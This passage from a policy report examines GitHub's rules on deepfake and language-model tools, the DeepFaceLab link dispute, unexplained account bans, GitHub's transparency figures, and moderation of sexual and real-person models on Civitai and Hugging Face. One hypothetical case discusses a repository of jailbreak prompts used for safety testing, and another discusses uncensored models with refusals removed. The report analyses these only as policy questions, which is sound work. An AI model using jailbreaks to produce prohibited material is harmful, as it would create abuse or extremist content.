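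The project's links to a pornography site were harder to defend. In 2022 Vice wrote that the fake Tom Cruise was "exactly two clicks" from the centre of non-consensual deepfake pornography. The first click led from the video to DeepFaceLab on GitHub, and the project's page linked several times to Mr. Deepfakes, a site for such pornography. MediaPost's *Google Bans Training For Deepfakes In Colab, Distancing Project From Porn* also reported those links. A copy of an older README on DagsHub, another hosting service, calls the site "the biggest NSFW English community" (NSFW means "not safe for work"). According to NCOSE, people who wanted to learn the program had to go to the site's forum because the main guide was there.

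This evidence supports NCOSE's complaint that GitHub was sending visitors to the site. NCOSE also claimed that iperov had co-founded Mr. Deepfakes, but cited no source. The links show that the project promoted the forum, but not who founded it.

Before GitHub's staff posted their notice closing the consultation, iperov wrote in the thread that GitHub would remove the repository in three days. The developer said that the repository had no direct links to intimate content, or that any such links no longer worked. In a second comment, iperov argued that removing projects like this one would drive deepfake researchers "underground" and leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on. The developer had spent several years on an improved method of face replacement and now planned to offer it to "VIP customers" instead of publishing it.

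A staff member answered that GitHub did not want to push this research out of public view and had contacted iperov "in the spirit of cooperation". The project could stay public with a few changes, and iperov could ask for more time. The staff member also said that projects on GitHub were generally expected not to link to sites that promote and distribute NCII.

Iperov later reported that GitHub's support staff had asked for the removal of links to mrdeepfakes.com. Iperov objected that the links led only to the forum, but this is a weak defence, since the forum belonged to a site for NCII and the older README had advertised the community as sexual. The argument about detection is stronger in principle, because researchers need examples of current fakes. But GitHub had asked for changes to the links, which would have left the code available for that research.

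The developer also warned that GitHub might still take down the repository a year later under another policy, even if the links were removed now. Staff did not respond to this. The concern was reasonable, because "suggest in any way" is broad enough to support further demands. But a test based on links is much easier to apply than one based on a developer's motives. Iperov could see exactly what had to change and could comply without altering the program.

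GitHub had reportedly used the same remedy before. According to NCOSE, GitHub suspended a popular interface for Stable Diffusion in late 2022 over links to add-ons that helped people generate sexual images of apparent minors. It restored the project in early 2023 after the links were removed.

The index record shows that the DeepFaceLab repository was still online on 12 July 2024, long after the three-day deadline. According to the record, its files had last changed in October 2023, so the disputed links were probably still there. NCOSE stated in an update of 11 October 2024 that GitHub had removed the repository, but it is public today. According to its page, the owner archived it on 13 November 2024, which made it read-only. The README no longer links to Mr. Deepfakes.

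NCOSE may nevertheless have seen a temporary removal. The developer iperov's profile later showed about 19,300 stars and 971 forks for DeepFaceLab, far fewer than in July 2024. A period offline between July and November could explain both the drop and NCOSE's statement. The records don't show why the counts fell or, if the project did go offline, whether GitHub or iperov took it down.

Mr. Deepfakes stayed online for about a year after the rule took effect. It closed in May 2025 because, according to a notice on the site, it had lost data and a "critical service provider", which the notice did not name (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025; 404 Media, *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). NCOSE had counted GitHub among the ten sites that sent Mr. Deepfakes the most visitors, but it published no later figures to show whether removing the links affected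 its traffic.

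## GitHub's present rule for language-model tools, tested on examples

Four months after Mr. Deepfakes closed, GitHub proposed to replace the rule under which it had asked iperov to remove links to that site. On 16 September 2025 a GitHub employee, jessephus (2025), posted a pull request that moved several acceptable-use rules to their own pages. Users had until 16 October to comment. The 2024 proposal had provoked an argument, but nobody argued in this thread. One participant wrote "Double check" and another posted a thumbs-up. jessephus merged the change on 23 October. According to its guide for contributors, GitHub normally updates its live site before it merges a policy change, so the new page on synthetic media and AI tools was probably in force by then.

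A comparison of GitHub's policies from June 2025 and May 2026 shows that their substance changed as well as their organisation. GitHub gave almost no reasons. jessephus described the change as a reorganisation of existing provisions "with additional guidance", and an automated summary by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, likewise lists the old section on synthetic media tools as having moved to a new page.

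| | Rule from May 2024 | Present rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Part of the page on misinformation and disinformation | A separate page |
| Technology | Synthetic or manipulated media | Large language models and any other synthetic or manipulated media tools |
| Prohibited purposes | NCII, misinformation and disinformation | CSAM, violent extremist content and NCII |
| Evidence | None listed | Configuration, marketing, documentation, links, maintainers' support and other relevant facts |

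The developer of a role-play project no longer has to work out whether a rule about deepfakes also applies to text. It is harder to explain why GitHub dropped disinformation from the rule, since the first reason it gave for regulating these tools was the 2024 elections. The tools rule therefore doesn't cover a game that generates news bulletins about an invented war. But GitHub still prohibits users from posting harmful misinformation, so the game's developer could break that rule by posting one of the bulletins as real news.

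### The wording of the rule

As in 2024, the rule covers projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" a prohibited use. It does not contain the words "jailbreak", "uncensored" or "role-play", or any reference to cruelty. To break this rule, a project must at least suggest one of the three prohibited kinds of material. Making a model write something its developer trained it to refuse is not enough by itself.

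"Support" is the broadest of the verbs. Read literally, it would cover almost any general-purpose language model, because a model that can write a love story can also write a sexual story about a child unless something prevents it. GitHub is very unlikely to intend that, and its staff said in 2024 that general-purpose tools were safe. The 2024 problem with "suggest in any way" also remains, because a single joke in a README could break the rule.

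GitHub narrows these verbs by promising to examine each project in context, including its configuration and marketing. In the lighthouse game, the configuration would include the character that loads when a player starts the program, and the marketing might be the author's posts about the game on social media. Links also count, as they did for DeepFaceLab, and so does "the nature of support provided by the project maintainers". If a player asked on the project's discussion page how to make the game produce fake nudes of a neighbour, and the author explained how, that reply would be evidence against the project even if its README was harmless.

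This list is more useful than the unnamed "other factors" that staff mentioned in 2024. An author can rewrite a README in a minute, but the default settings and a year of replies to users are harder to disguise.

The list ends with any other facts that "indicate a likelihood of furthering" a prohibited use. GitHub does not say how high the likelihood must be. The rule therefore combines two of the three grounds that Gorwa and Veale describe, intended use and likely use, and moderators can act before anybody has misused the project.

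The tools rule has no exception for research or fiction. GitHub also promised in its 2024 announcement to consider "proportionate responses to possible abuse", but it did not write that promise into the rule either.

### Whether the definitions cover fiction

For each prohibited purpose, the rule refers to GitHub's other policies, so authors have to read several pages to learn what it covers. GitHub can also widen the rule by editing any of those policies.

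GitHub's definition of CSAM clearly includes fiction. Its page on child sexual exploitation prohibits "depicting sexualized minors in any form" and lists textual fantasies, cartoons, drawings, simulations and AI-generated content. It has no exception for art or research. This goes further than American law, under which the government cannot punish a written story unless it is obscene. The word "sexualized" gives moderators a little discretion. They could reasonably allow a novel in which an adult remembers being abused, if it describes the crime without presenting the child as an object of desire, but GitHub does not define the word.

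GitHub's page on terrorism and violent extremism covers propaganda, manifestos and other media "intended to praise or spread" an extremist ideology, so the author's intention matters. GitHub accepts that such material may have legitimate uses in exceptional cases, and gives academic research, training data, journalism and counter-terrorism as examples. Novels and games are not listed, but the words "for instance" show that the list is not exhaustive. Users must keep the material to a minimum and place it in an educational, documentary or critical context. GitHub may still remove it if staff think somebody could misuse it.

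The rule describes NCII as "sexually explicit media of people without their consent". A wholly fictional adult probably falls outside this definition, because an invented person can't give or refuse consent. A realistic, sexually explicit picture of an actual neighbour, made without consent, falls inside it. The wording does not settle whether sexual prose about that neighbour also counts, but the argument that it does is stronger than it was in 2024, because the rule now treats language models, which mainly produce text, as one kind of synthetic media tool.

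GitHub's general rules on sex and violence apply to what users post, including text. The obscenity page prohibits sexual material with little purpose beyond provoking "an erotic or shocking response", but staff may allow it in an artistic context.

GitHub's rules on violence differ slightly. The general list in its acceptable-use policies prohibits content that "gratuitously depicts or glorifies violence". The more detailed page omits "gratuitously" from its main prohibition, which covers content that "depicts or glorifies violence or physical harm against human beings or animals". On its own, that wording would rule out violent literature such as the *Iliad*, but on the same page GitHub accepts "creative works" as a legitimate reason to post violent content. GitHub objects especially to violence that other users can't easily avoid, such as a bloody profile picture. A clear warning helps,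 and GitHub may show the content only to people who choose to see it.

The five projects below are invented, and the conclusions about them are this report's interpretation of GitHub's published rules.

### A collection of jailbreak prompts

A tester at a small company collects 300 prompts that have made chatbots answer requests they should have refused. The tester keeps them in a repository, sorted by subject. A script sends them to the company's own model and counts how many still work.

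Most of the collection is clearly outside the tools rule. A prompt that makes a model insult the user or reveal its hidden instructions serves none of the three prohibited purposes.

GitHub's dual-use rule for security research also supports the tester's case, but only by analogy. A moderator could decide that a rule about technical harms doesn't apply to prompts.

Safety testers most need to check whether a model will write material such as extremist propaganda or sexual content about minors, and a prompt that succeeds literally supports the creation of that material. For propaganda, testers can point to GitHub's allowance for research and training data, and a small, labelled set of prompts would have a good chance of being allowed. GitHub makes no such allowance for sexual material about minors, and a prompt that describes a sexualised child may itself be a "textual fantasy", whatever its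 purpose. Testers would be wise to keep that category out of the public repository and to check any saved model answers for it, since those are also content.

The outcome for the extremist prompts could depend on the README. It should explain what the tests measure, which answers count as failures, and whom to contact about a problem. If the tester instead used the README to advertise the collection as a quick way to get propaganda out of any chatbot, it would suggest a prohibited use, even with the same prompts.

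### A horror role-play program

In this program the player is a prisoner in an abandoned hospital, and a language model narrates what the jailer does. The scenes contain graphic torture of fictional adults but no sex. The author has stored a few sample scenes in the repository.

The tools rule does not apply, because torture is not one of the three purposes it covers, no matter how detailed the description is. The violence rules apply to the samples, but they do not clearly extend to scenes that players later generate on their own computers, since nobody has posted those on GitHub. The samples have a legitimate purpose as part of a creative work, and visitors see them only after opening the project.

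Whether a sample is gratuitous depends on its context and placement. GitHub displays the README on a repository's front page, so a long mutilation scene there would be harder to defend than a short excerpt in a separate file. The author could add a warning and move the most graphic scene out of the README. After those changes, GitHub might still require visitors to opt in, but it would have little reason to disable the project.

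A different README could make the same program unacceptable. If it encouraged players to enter a former partner's name and send that person the resulting scene, the author would be promoting threats against real people. GitHub prohibits this on the same page where it prohibits violent content. That page refers to harming "human beings or animals", so it does not obviously cover cruelty to a model, which critics alleged in the torture dispute of autumn 2026.

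### A character file that sexualises a fictional child

A user uploads one text file for use in a chat program. It describes an invented twelve-year-old in sexual terms. The repository has no pictures, and the character is not based on a real child.

GitHub's rules clearly prohibit this file. It is a written depiction of a sexualised minor, so it breaks the rule on child exploitation even if no one loads it into a model. It also breaks the tools rule, because a character file is meant to make a model write about that character.

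No README could make the project comply with the rule. A notice that the character is fictional wouldn't matter, because the rule expressly covers fantasies. If the author changed the stated age to nineteen but still described a schoolchild, moderators who looked at the context would have good reason to ignore the number. The author would have to delete the sexual material, including from the repository's history.

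Context matters only where it is unclear whether a character is sexualised. A file for a twelve-year-old detective is harmless. A school drama in which two fifteen-year-olds fall in love is probably acceptable if the file contains nothing sexual, but the author would have to consider what the model might add. A default instruction that keeps the romance non-sexual would be useful evidence, because GitHub considers a project's configuration.

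The consequences can be more serious than in the other examples. GitHub may suspend the account and report illegal activity to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives such reports. GitHub may also use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material. This would not detect a newly written character file, so GitHub would need a report or some other review to find it.

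A flat ban is easy to apply, and moderators don't have to judge literary merit. Its weakness is that it puts an invented character in the same category as a recording of real abuse.

### Extremist speeches for a novel

A novelist writing about a violent political movement builds a program that generates speeches for the movement's leader. The novel condemns the movement, but the plot only makes sense if the speeches are persuasive.

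This is the hardest of the five cases. The novelist does not intend to praise or spread the ideology, which favours the project under GitHub's definition. But the program is designed to write text that looks exactly like propaganda, and anyone can post a speech elsewhere without the novel's context. The tools rule names "violent extremist propaganda" and makes no exception for imitations.

Fiction is also a weaker defense here than under the violence rule, because GitHub names creative works as a legitimate reason to post graphic violence but not extremist material. A generator fits badly with the requirement to keep such material to a minimum, because it can produce as many speeches as the user wants. One finished speech in a chapter would be much easier to defend.

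Whether the movement exists probably matters most. A speech for an invented party in an invented country can't recruit anybody to that party, although it could still glorify violence against a real ethnic group. If the program included the name, slogans and enemies of an existing terrorist organisation, GitHub would have strong grounds to remove it even if it believed the novelist.

The README should identify the movement as fictional and include a passage from the novel that shows how other characters respond to the leader. The novelist could also change the program to write whole scenes, with hecklers and doubts, instead of stand-alone speeches. That would be better evidence than a disclaimer because it changes what users get by default. The project would have no case if the novelist promised that the speeches were convincing enough to win real followers.

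### An uncensored general model

A developer publishes a small language model with its trained refusals removed, along with the code that removed them. The model will write a murder scene, explain the side effects of a drug or tell a crude joke. It will also produce all three kinds of prohibited material if asked.

GitHub's present rule does not prohibit uncensored models as such. In the 2024 discussion that GitHub hosted, a staff member said that uncensored models for research would generally be acceptable. That statement was about the older rule, which did not mention language models, CSAM or extremism. It is still the best available indication of GitHub's approach, but developers can't be sure it applies to the present rule.

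The result depends on what "likelihood" means. The more workable reading is that something about the project must make a prohibited use more likely than it would be with any other model of similar ability. Training on an extremist forum would meet that test, as would a default character who is a sexualised child, but willingness to answer a wide range of questions would not. Removing refusals makes every prohibited use easier, so some users will probably misuse any uncensored model. If that were enough, GitHub would have to remove all such models, along with many ordinary ones that people can easily modify.

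On this reading, the README is important but should not be decisive. The developer could use it to explain that the original model refused too many harmless medical and literary requests, and publish tests that show the difference. If the developer instead boasted in the README that the model would write sexual stories about children, GitHub could remove the project on that basis alone. GitHub could therefore treat two identical models differently because one developer was more candid, unless moderators seriously consider the rest of the evidence.

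If GitHub disables a project over its README, the developer can request reinstatement by agreeing to correct the violation, for example by deleting a sentence. A developer who denies that there was a violation can appeal instead, and could argue that the moderator misread a research project or that disabling it was too severe. A human must decide every appeal.

### GitLab and the "spirit" of its policy

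GitLab, another large code-hosting service, has much more general rules. Its acceptable-use policy bars users from hosting anything that is "vulgar, obscene, or pornographic, or gratuitously depicts or glorifies violence". The policy does not mention creative works, warnings or opt-in viewing. The horror program would therefore be at greater risk of removal there than on GitHub, because its author would have no exception to cite and would have to persuade staff that the samples were neither vulgar nor gratuitous. SourceHut's terms also prohibit explicit sexual content and make no exception for artistic work.

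GitLab has no equivalent of GitHub's rule on language-model tools. It prohibits attempts to get around safety filters, but only for users of its own AI services. The tester could store the 300 jailbreak prompts on GitLab without breaking that clause, but would break it by trying them on GitLab's assistant, Duo. The clauses against promoting illegal activity and exploiting or harming people would cover the worst versions of the other projects. An uncensored model might also break GitLab's rule against using its services "for the primary purpose of distributing content", since a repository that contains little except weights could fit that description.

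GitLab also reserves the power to stop uses that go against "the spirit of this policy, even if that use is not expressly forbidden". GitHub claims "full discretion" in its acceptable-use policies, but that discretion concerns how it responds to a violation.

A sensible argument for such a power is that a host with GitLab's clause could have removed DeepNude in 2019 without stretching a rule about pornography. But before publishing a project, authors can't check whether it fits the spirit of a policy. The novelist and the developer of the uncensored model would have to guess how staff feel about uses GitLab has never described. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear terms in Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

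According to OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026), Codeberg's new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. The rule therefore concerns how the code was written, not what it produces. SourceHut adopted a similar rule in August 2026, but DeVault also announced that software which directly enables the use of generative AI would be unwelcome. That condition would exclude the lighthouse game even if its author had written all the code by hand.

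## Bans without stated reasons, and what GitHub's figures show

Detailed rules are of little use to developers who lose a project without knowing which rule GitHub applied. In late 2025 this happened to many people who make mods (user-made additions and changes) for erotic video games. 404 Media's *Github Banned a Ton of Adult Game Developers and Won't Explain Why* reports the community's estimate that 80 to 90 repositories, containing the work of 40 to 50 people, went offline, many of them in late November and early December. Many of the affected accounts belonged to people who modified games by Illusion, a defunct Japanese studio.

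One banned account held more than 40 repositories with work by more than 30 contributors, so banning it cut off dozens of people. GitHub did not tell most of the suspended users which terms they had broken. These users said they had thought their projects were acceptable and had taken care not to store anything explicit in the repositories.

### What the projects did

The developer Sauceke lost their GitHub account in mid-November. Their profile had described one project, LoveMachine, as support for interactive sex toys in more than 20 games. Such a plugin links a game to a device and, like a role-play chat program, need not contain any sexual scenes.

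Some other mods for Illusion's games come closer to being sexual content themselves. Before the bans, Ecosyste.ms listed an account called IllusionMods with English-language launchers, a virtual-reality plugin and large fan translations. A launcher only starts a game, but a translation contains its dialogue. GitHub may remove graphic depictions of sexual acts, including text, so a translation could break the rule even if it contains no images.

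GitHub may have had other reasons. Staff may have thought that some characters looked underage and applied the much stricter ban on sexualised minors. A repository that included the studio's own code could raise a copyright problem. An automated spam filter might also have flagged some accounts by mistake. GitHub may have been right about some of the projects, but owners would need to respond differently to each of these problems.

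GitHub merged its reorganised acceptable-use rules, including the new page on AI tools, on 23 October, about three weeks before Sauceke's suspension. The timing doesn't establish the reason for the suspension, and the AI tools rule is a poor explanation because it covers language models and synthetic media, and most game mods are neither.

GitHub does not seem to have banned all software for sex toys. In an online discussion of the bans, one reader noticed that Buttplug.io, a better-known project for controlling such devices, was still on GitHub. Moderators may have been responding to reports about particular accounts, as they did with DeepNude in 2019, but nobody has shown that they were.

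### What the bans mean for AI fiction tools

The bans are a close precedent for sexual role-play software. The material was fictional, and American law generally protects sexual fiction about adults unless it is obscene. The code could also be much less explicit than the finished game.

Suppose the lighthouse game's developer adds an optional romance between the keeper and an adult visitor. The developer could write an honest README and leave out explicit samples, much as the mod developers say they did, and still lose the whole account. The bans show that developers can't rely on their own reading of the rules. It's unclear from these cases how likely a ban is, since other sexually themed projects stayed online.

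Other developers also can't learn from an unexplained ban. When GitHub asked iperov to remove links to a pornography site from DeepFaceLab, anyone with a similar project could see what to avoid. The mod developers could only guess at the reason for their ban, and a cautious developer of AI fiction might respond by removing far more than the rules require.

Sauceke had mirrored the code before the ban, but told 404 Media that the mirrors kept up only with code changes. The ban removed the tickets, pull requests, changelogs and past release builds, which Sauceke called "pretty much vital to our work". A banned role-play project would lose the same things, including the ready-made versions that players without programming skills depend on.

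According to 404 Media, the modding community considered moving to other platforms, such as GitGoon. Moving to GitLab or SourceHut could lead to the same problem, because both restrict explicit sexual material. Users may also distrust an unfamiliar host. One participant in the online discussion said people were suspicious of Bypass Paywalls Clean, a browser add-on, because its code is on a Russian site. The add-on moved there after copyright complaints forced it off GitHub and GitLab.

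It is unclear whether GitHub reversed any of the bans. IllusionMods' *IllusionLibs*, a collection of code libraries for modifying the studio's games, appears to have been online in April 2026. GitHub may have restored it or may never have taken it down.

### Unexplained suspensions outside adult games

Developers with no connection to sexual content have made similar complaints. PC Gamer's *An MVP of ultrawide patches for triple-A games* reports that patches by the developer Lyall, which made well-known games work on very wide screens, vanished from GitHub in 2025. Lyall didn't know why and had appealed.

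Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources* describes a similar experience. Roelof Temmingh, who created the investigation program Maltego, was adding links to a list of online research tools when the page and the account disappeared from public view.

Some owners regain access to their work without learning why they were suspended. On 28 January, Miyakoshi (2026) wrote to a mailing list for brain researchers, in *My Github account hosting the OneOverF discussion is suspended*, that GitHub's support team had not yet replied, and wondered whether figures copied from scientific papers had triggered the suspension. The next day, Masherov (2026) wrote in the same thread that access had returned, and asked what had caused the suspension so that the group would not accidentally break a rule.

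In *Migrating Off GitHub*, a developer complains that GitHub barred the Lightning Dev Kit project from GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other automated jobs, over unspecified violations. Even an inquiry through a large corporate customer produced no explanation.

These accounts come from people GitHub restricted, and people with a grievance are more likely to write about it. A suspended spammer could also claim not to know why. But the complaints involve people in very different fields, some of them well known, so it is harder to dismiss them all as evasions. The complaints also weaken the theory that GitHub singled out the mod developers for their sexual subject matter.

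*GitHub Graveyard*, from a personal blog, lists suspensions of people who modify games, many of whom say they never received an email. *Getting deleted from GitHub*, by the same author, discusses another theory, the common belief that mass reporting causes such suspensions. Its examples are mods for Hypixel SkyBlock, a popular Minecraft game. Criminals imitate these mods to spread malware.

Several people lost their accounts after interacting with the same repository. A reporting campaign could explain this, but an automated filter that confused the genuine project with its malicious imitations would explain it equally well, so the blog doesn't prove the theory. The cause matters for disputed AI projects because critics also called for mass reports in September 2026. If the number of reports can trigger a suspension, organised opponents can partly control what stays online.

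### The vx-underground ban

In October 2026 GitHub banned vx-underground, a malware archive that security researchers use. It is unclear which rule GitHub applied or whether it later lifted the ban.

The case is a useful test because the archive has an obvious defence under the 2021 dual-use rule, which allows people to publish malware for research.

That defence would not help if GitHub had acted for another reason. A malware archive might contain code stolen from a company or personal data from a victim's computer, and the dual-use rule allows neither. The archive's maintainers would need to know the reason for the ban before they could decide whether to defend their research or delete a file. Maintainers of a published jailbreak collection could have the same problem, since staff might object to the prompts, a model's stored answers or a real person's details in one of the examples.

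### How an appeal works

GitHub calls a request for reinstatement an appeal only if the owner disputes the decision. The process has five steps:

1. The owner submits GitHub's Appeal and Reinstatement form.
2. An owner who accepts the violation removes the material and agrees not to break the rules again. An owner who disputes it explains why GitHub should change its decision.
3. A staff member reviews the appeal. GitHub will change its decision if the original one was mistaken, if the material was lawful and compatible with its terms, or if a less severe measure would be enough.
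4. If the reviewer also made the original decision and wants to uphold it, a different member of staff reviews the appeal independently.
5. GitHub answers with a final decision.

The fourth step is a safeguard because someone who did not make the original decision must review an appeal before GitHub rejects it. GitHub can also choose a less severe measure, which is valuable for large accounts. The owner of the account with more than 40 repositories could argue that GitHub should disable the few that broke a rule and restore the others.

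An owner who doesn't know the reason for a ban can't remove the offending material, as Nixx found in 2015. The owner can still argue that the project complies with the terms, but the user-safety part of GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* alone lists nine kinds of prohibited content and conduct. The appeal may therefore address the wrong one, which wastes both the owner's and the reviewer's time.

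Some users may be unable to reach the form. *GitHub Suspended My Account Without Warning* (Hamza's Legacy, 2026) describes a developer losing access while editing a README in May. The suspension notice linked to GitHub's support service, but the link led to the login page, which sent the developer back to the notice.

Users in the European Union have more protection because the Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons for restricting content. In its summary of GitHub's process, git.law, a service for drafting and reviewing contracts, also says EU users may have additional rights.

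### The published figures

GitHub publishes statistics on removals and appeals in its Transparency Center. In April 2026, it announced data for all of 2025 and clearer charts of abuse-related restrictions, appeals and reinstatements in *Developer policy update*. Tucker (2026) introduced a further update in a 29 September post with the same main title, but the latest complete year of data is still 2025.

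The figures measure different things, so one can't simply add them up.

| Figure | What it counts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Projects removed over copyright | Repositories taken down after DMCA notices | One notice can affect thousands of forks |
| Circumvention claims | Complaints that a tool gets around copyright protection | Counts complaints, not removals |
| Abuse-related reinstatements | Restrictions that GitHub lifts after acting under its acceptable-use rules | Leaves out spam, phishing and malware |
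| Trade-control reinstatements | Restrictions that GitHub lifts after acting under trade sanctions | Has nothing to do with disturbing content |
| Government takedown requests | Requests from governments to remove content | GitHub may block the material in one country only |
| Requests for user information | Demands to disclose information about users | Does not measure removals |

The copyright figures are the largest. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub removed 47,228 projects in 2025 and counted 645 circumvention claims. Both numbers were records, and the claims rose more than 40% in a year.

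The number of removed projects can rise much faster than the number of complaints. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* reports that notices rose from 964 in the second half of 2023 to 1,041 in the first half of 2024, while removed projects nearly tripled, from 6,358 to 18,472. GitHub attributed the jump largely to a single takedown.

An even larger case followed in 2026. In *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, Van der Sar describes a notice about four files in a program that unlocks paid features of a game-cheating app. GitHub applied the notice to every fork of the project. The notice affected more than twice as many repositories as GitHub removed over copyright in all of 2025. The original repository stayed online without the four files.

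Forks can distort the count for AI projects in the same way. If a popular chat program had 10,000 forks and GitHub removed all of them over one file, the total would rise by 10,000, although staff might have made only one decision. The figures may also understate the effect of the 2025 bans. If GitHub recorded the ban on the account with more than 40 repositories as a single restriction, its figures would barely reflect the effect on the 30 or more contributors.

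Circumvention claims may become more important for jailbreak projects. GitHub expects new disputes under Section 1201 over AI systems, model inspection and safety research, and has asked developers about their experiences before the next US review of exemptions in 2027. The law fits most jailbreaks poorly, because a model's trained refusals mostly limit what it will write, not access to copyrighted works. The exemptions allow people to get around a protection measure but don't legalise distributing tools for doing so.

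*GitHub Transparency Report*, an independent dataset of the company's figures from 2014 to 2024, separates government requests to take material down from requests to identify users. It gives only ranges for national-security demands because GitHub does not publish exact numbers. GitHub's *2022 Transparency Report* (2023) lists geoblocking as an alternative to worldwide removal, so readers could not tell from the number of requests whether a satirical project that one government dislikes remained available everywhere else.

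### Why a reinstatement rate would not be an error rate

GitHub's *Appeals and other reinstatements* counts a project as reinstated whether its owner won an appeal or corrected a violation. Suppose GitHub restricts 100 projects and later restores 30 of them, 25 after the owners corrected violations and five after staff admitted a mistake. The reinstatement rate would be 30%, but GitHub would have admitted a mistake in only 5% of cases.

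Even the smaller figure could be far from the true error rate. Some owners who had followed the rules might delete a harmless file because that seemed quicker than arguing. Others might move to another host, fail to reach the form or never notice that an old project had disappeared. Staff could also reject a sound appeal. The figure would be too high, however, if GitHub restored projects that had broken a rule because a milder measure would do.

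GitHub may restrict a project in December and restore it in January, so dividing one year's reinstatements by the same year's restrictions compares partly different groups of projects. Calculating an accurate reinstatement rate would require following the same projects from restriction to final decision.

GitHub's abuse figures exclude spam, phishing and malware, so they may miss some of the cases above. If GitHub banned vx-underground for malware, neither the ban nor a reversal would belong in the figures. The figures would also exclude any mod developers or researchers whom a spam filter caught by mistake. They may therefore leave out the enforcement that GitHub automates most, which is probably where many of the mistakes occur.

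The independent dataset has no category for AI role-play or jailbreak projects, so its totals don't show whether GitHub removed hundreds of them or almost none. It also has no category for reports that staff rejected, so outsiders can't work out how often GitHub sides with the owner when people complain about a project, or whether a hundred complaints have more effect than one.

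## Uncensored and sexual models on Hugging Face and Civitai, 2024 to 2026

GitHub's removal figures also don't show how many copies of a project survive elsewhere. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, then withdrew it within hours because they had missed required "toxicity testing". By then, several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

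404 Media concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet, which is true of copies on private computers. The two hosts could still have deleted the public copies to make the model harder for casual users to find. They had little reason to, because the fact that the model wasn't tested doesn't show that it would have failed the test. Hugging Face also blocked GPT-4chan too late to stop copying in 2022, but its staff at least knew what that model wrote.

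### Civitai and its suppliers

Civitai offers image models for download and also runs them on its own site, so it can filter some of what its users make. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that users had tried to generate sexual images of children and of real people. Executives at OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generator, had said some of the results "could be categorized as child pornography".

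404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes filters that both companies added within days. One of Civitai's filters blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, though reporters could still generate sexual images of other celebrities. The other changed any request with a mature theme to steer the model away from depicting children. Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by the evening of its first day. That figure counts requests with mature themes and doesn't measure how many users wanted images of children.

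OctoML's filter was much broader than Civitai's, which depended on who was in the picture. Like GitHub's 2019 rule on pornography, OctoML's filter depended on how explicit the picture was. It blocked a request for a nude woman even though the request named nobody, so it also stopped lawful images of invented adults.

OctoML then ended its relationship with Civitai. Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML, and by that Saturday it said it had found a possible replacement. OctoML's withdrawal had a limited effect because other companies also rent out computers.

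Civitai lost the ability to take card payments in May 2025, when its payment company cut it off over sexual content. A few days later, it banned models and images of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act.

Civitai wrote and enforced the ban because its suppliers had made the old rule too expensive to keep. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the host, not its payment processor, to explain decisions and hear complaints. An uploader could therefore appeal a removal to Civitai, but Civitai could not restore the model without risking its income again.

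The ban has a good justification, since few of the people depicted had consented. But it is wider than necessary, because it covers satire and harmless portraits as well as fake nudes.

### Adult games on itch.io

Payment companies put similar pressure on fiction two months later, in July 2025. Itch.io, an online shop for independent games, hid all its adult games from search and browsing pages and said payment companies were examining its content. The Australian campaign group Collective Shout had urged those companies to act over *No Mercy*, a game about sexual violence that itch.io had already banned in April.

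It was hard to establish who had made the decision. Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites. Valve, which runs the larger shop Steam and removed some games in the same month, replied that payment companies had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand. Each company could therefore attribute the decision to another, and developers had no single decision to appeal.

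The case for intervention was weaker at itch.io than at Civitai, whose ban protected identifiable people from models made in their likeness. Most of the games on itch.io were about invented characters. itch.io also hid every adult game, whatever its content, because of a complaint that had started with one game. It later began to relist free games, which involve no card payment.

A role-play project on GitHub is less exposed to pressure from payment companies because GitHub does not sell it. If the developer of the lighthouse game added a romance and sold the new version on itch.io, a payment company's rules could keep players from finding it.

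### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the best measurement of what Civitai hosted before the ban. It covers every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, a total of 34,439 models with almost 15 million downloads.

Hawkins and colleagues treated all of these as deepfake models, meaning models intended to produce images, sexual or not, of an identifiable person. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw". These tags may understate how many models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited such images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they had to infer each model's purpose from its tags and description.

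Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. The tag also covered people who were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had posted 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. A host could therefore have removed a large share of the collection by suspending a few accounts.

The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 models from two popular families of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding models with few downloads.

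| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the sample | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of identifiable people | 197 | 1,884 |
| Models advertised as sexual | 222 | 397 |
| Downloads of models of identifiable people | About 78,000 a month | About 1.5 million in total |
| Downloads of models advertised as sexual | About 703,000 a month | About 730,000 in total |

The columns are not directly comparable. The Civitai sample included only small add-ons, the usual form of a deepfake model, while the Hugging Face sample also included other kinds of model. The two hosts count downloads over different periods. The table does support the narrower conclusion that Civitai was the main source for models of particular people, while most of the sexual models on Hugging Face did not depict a particular person.

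Different rules may explain part of this. Hugging Face's consent rule covered models of real people. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people but not models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual sample images. Hugging Face did not fully enforce its stricter rule, and none of the model cards that Hawkins and colleagues examined there mentioned consent.

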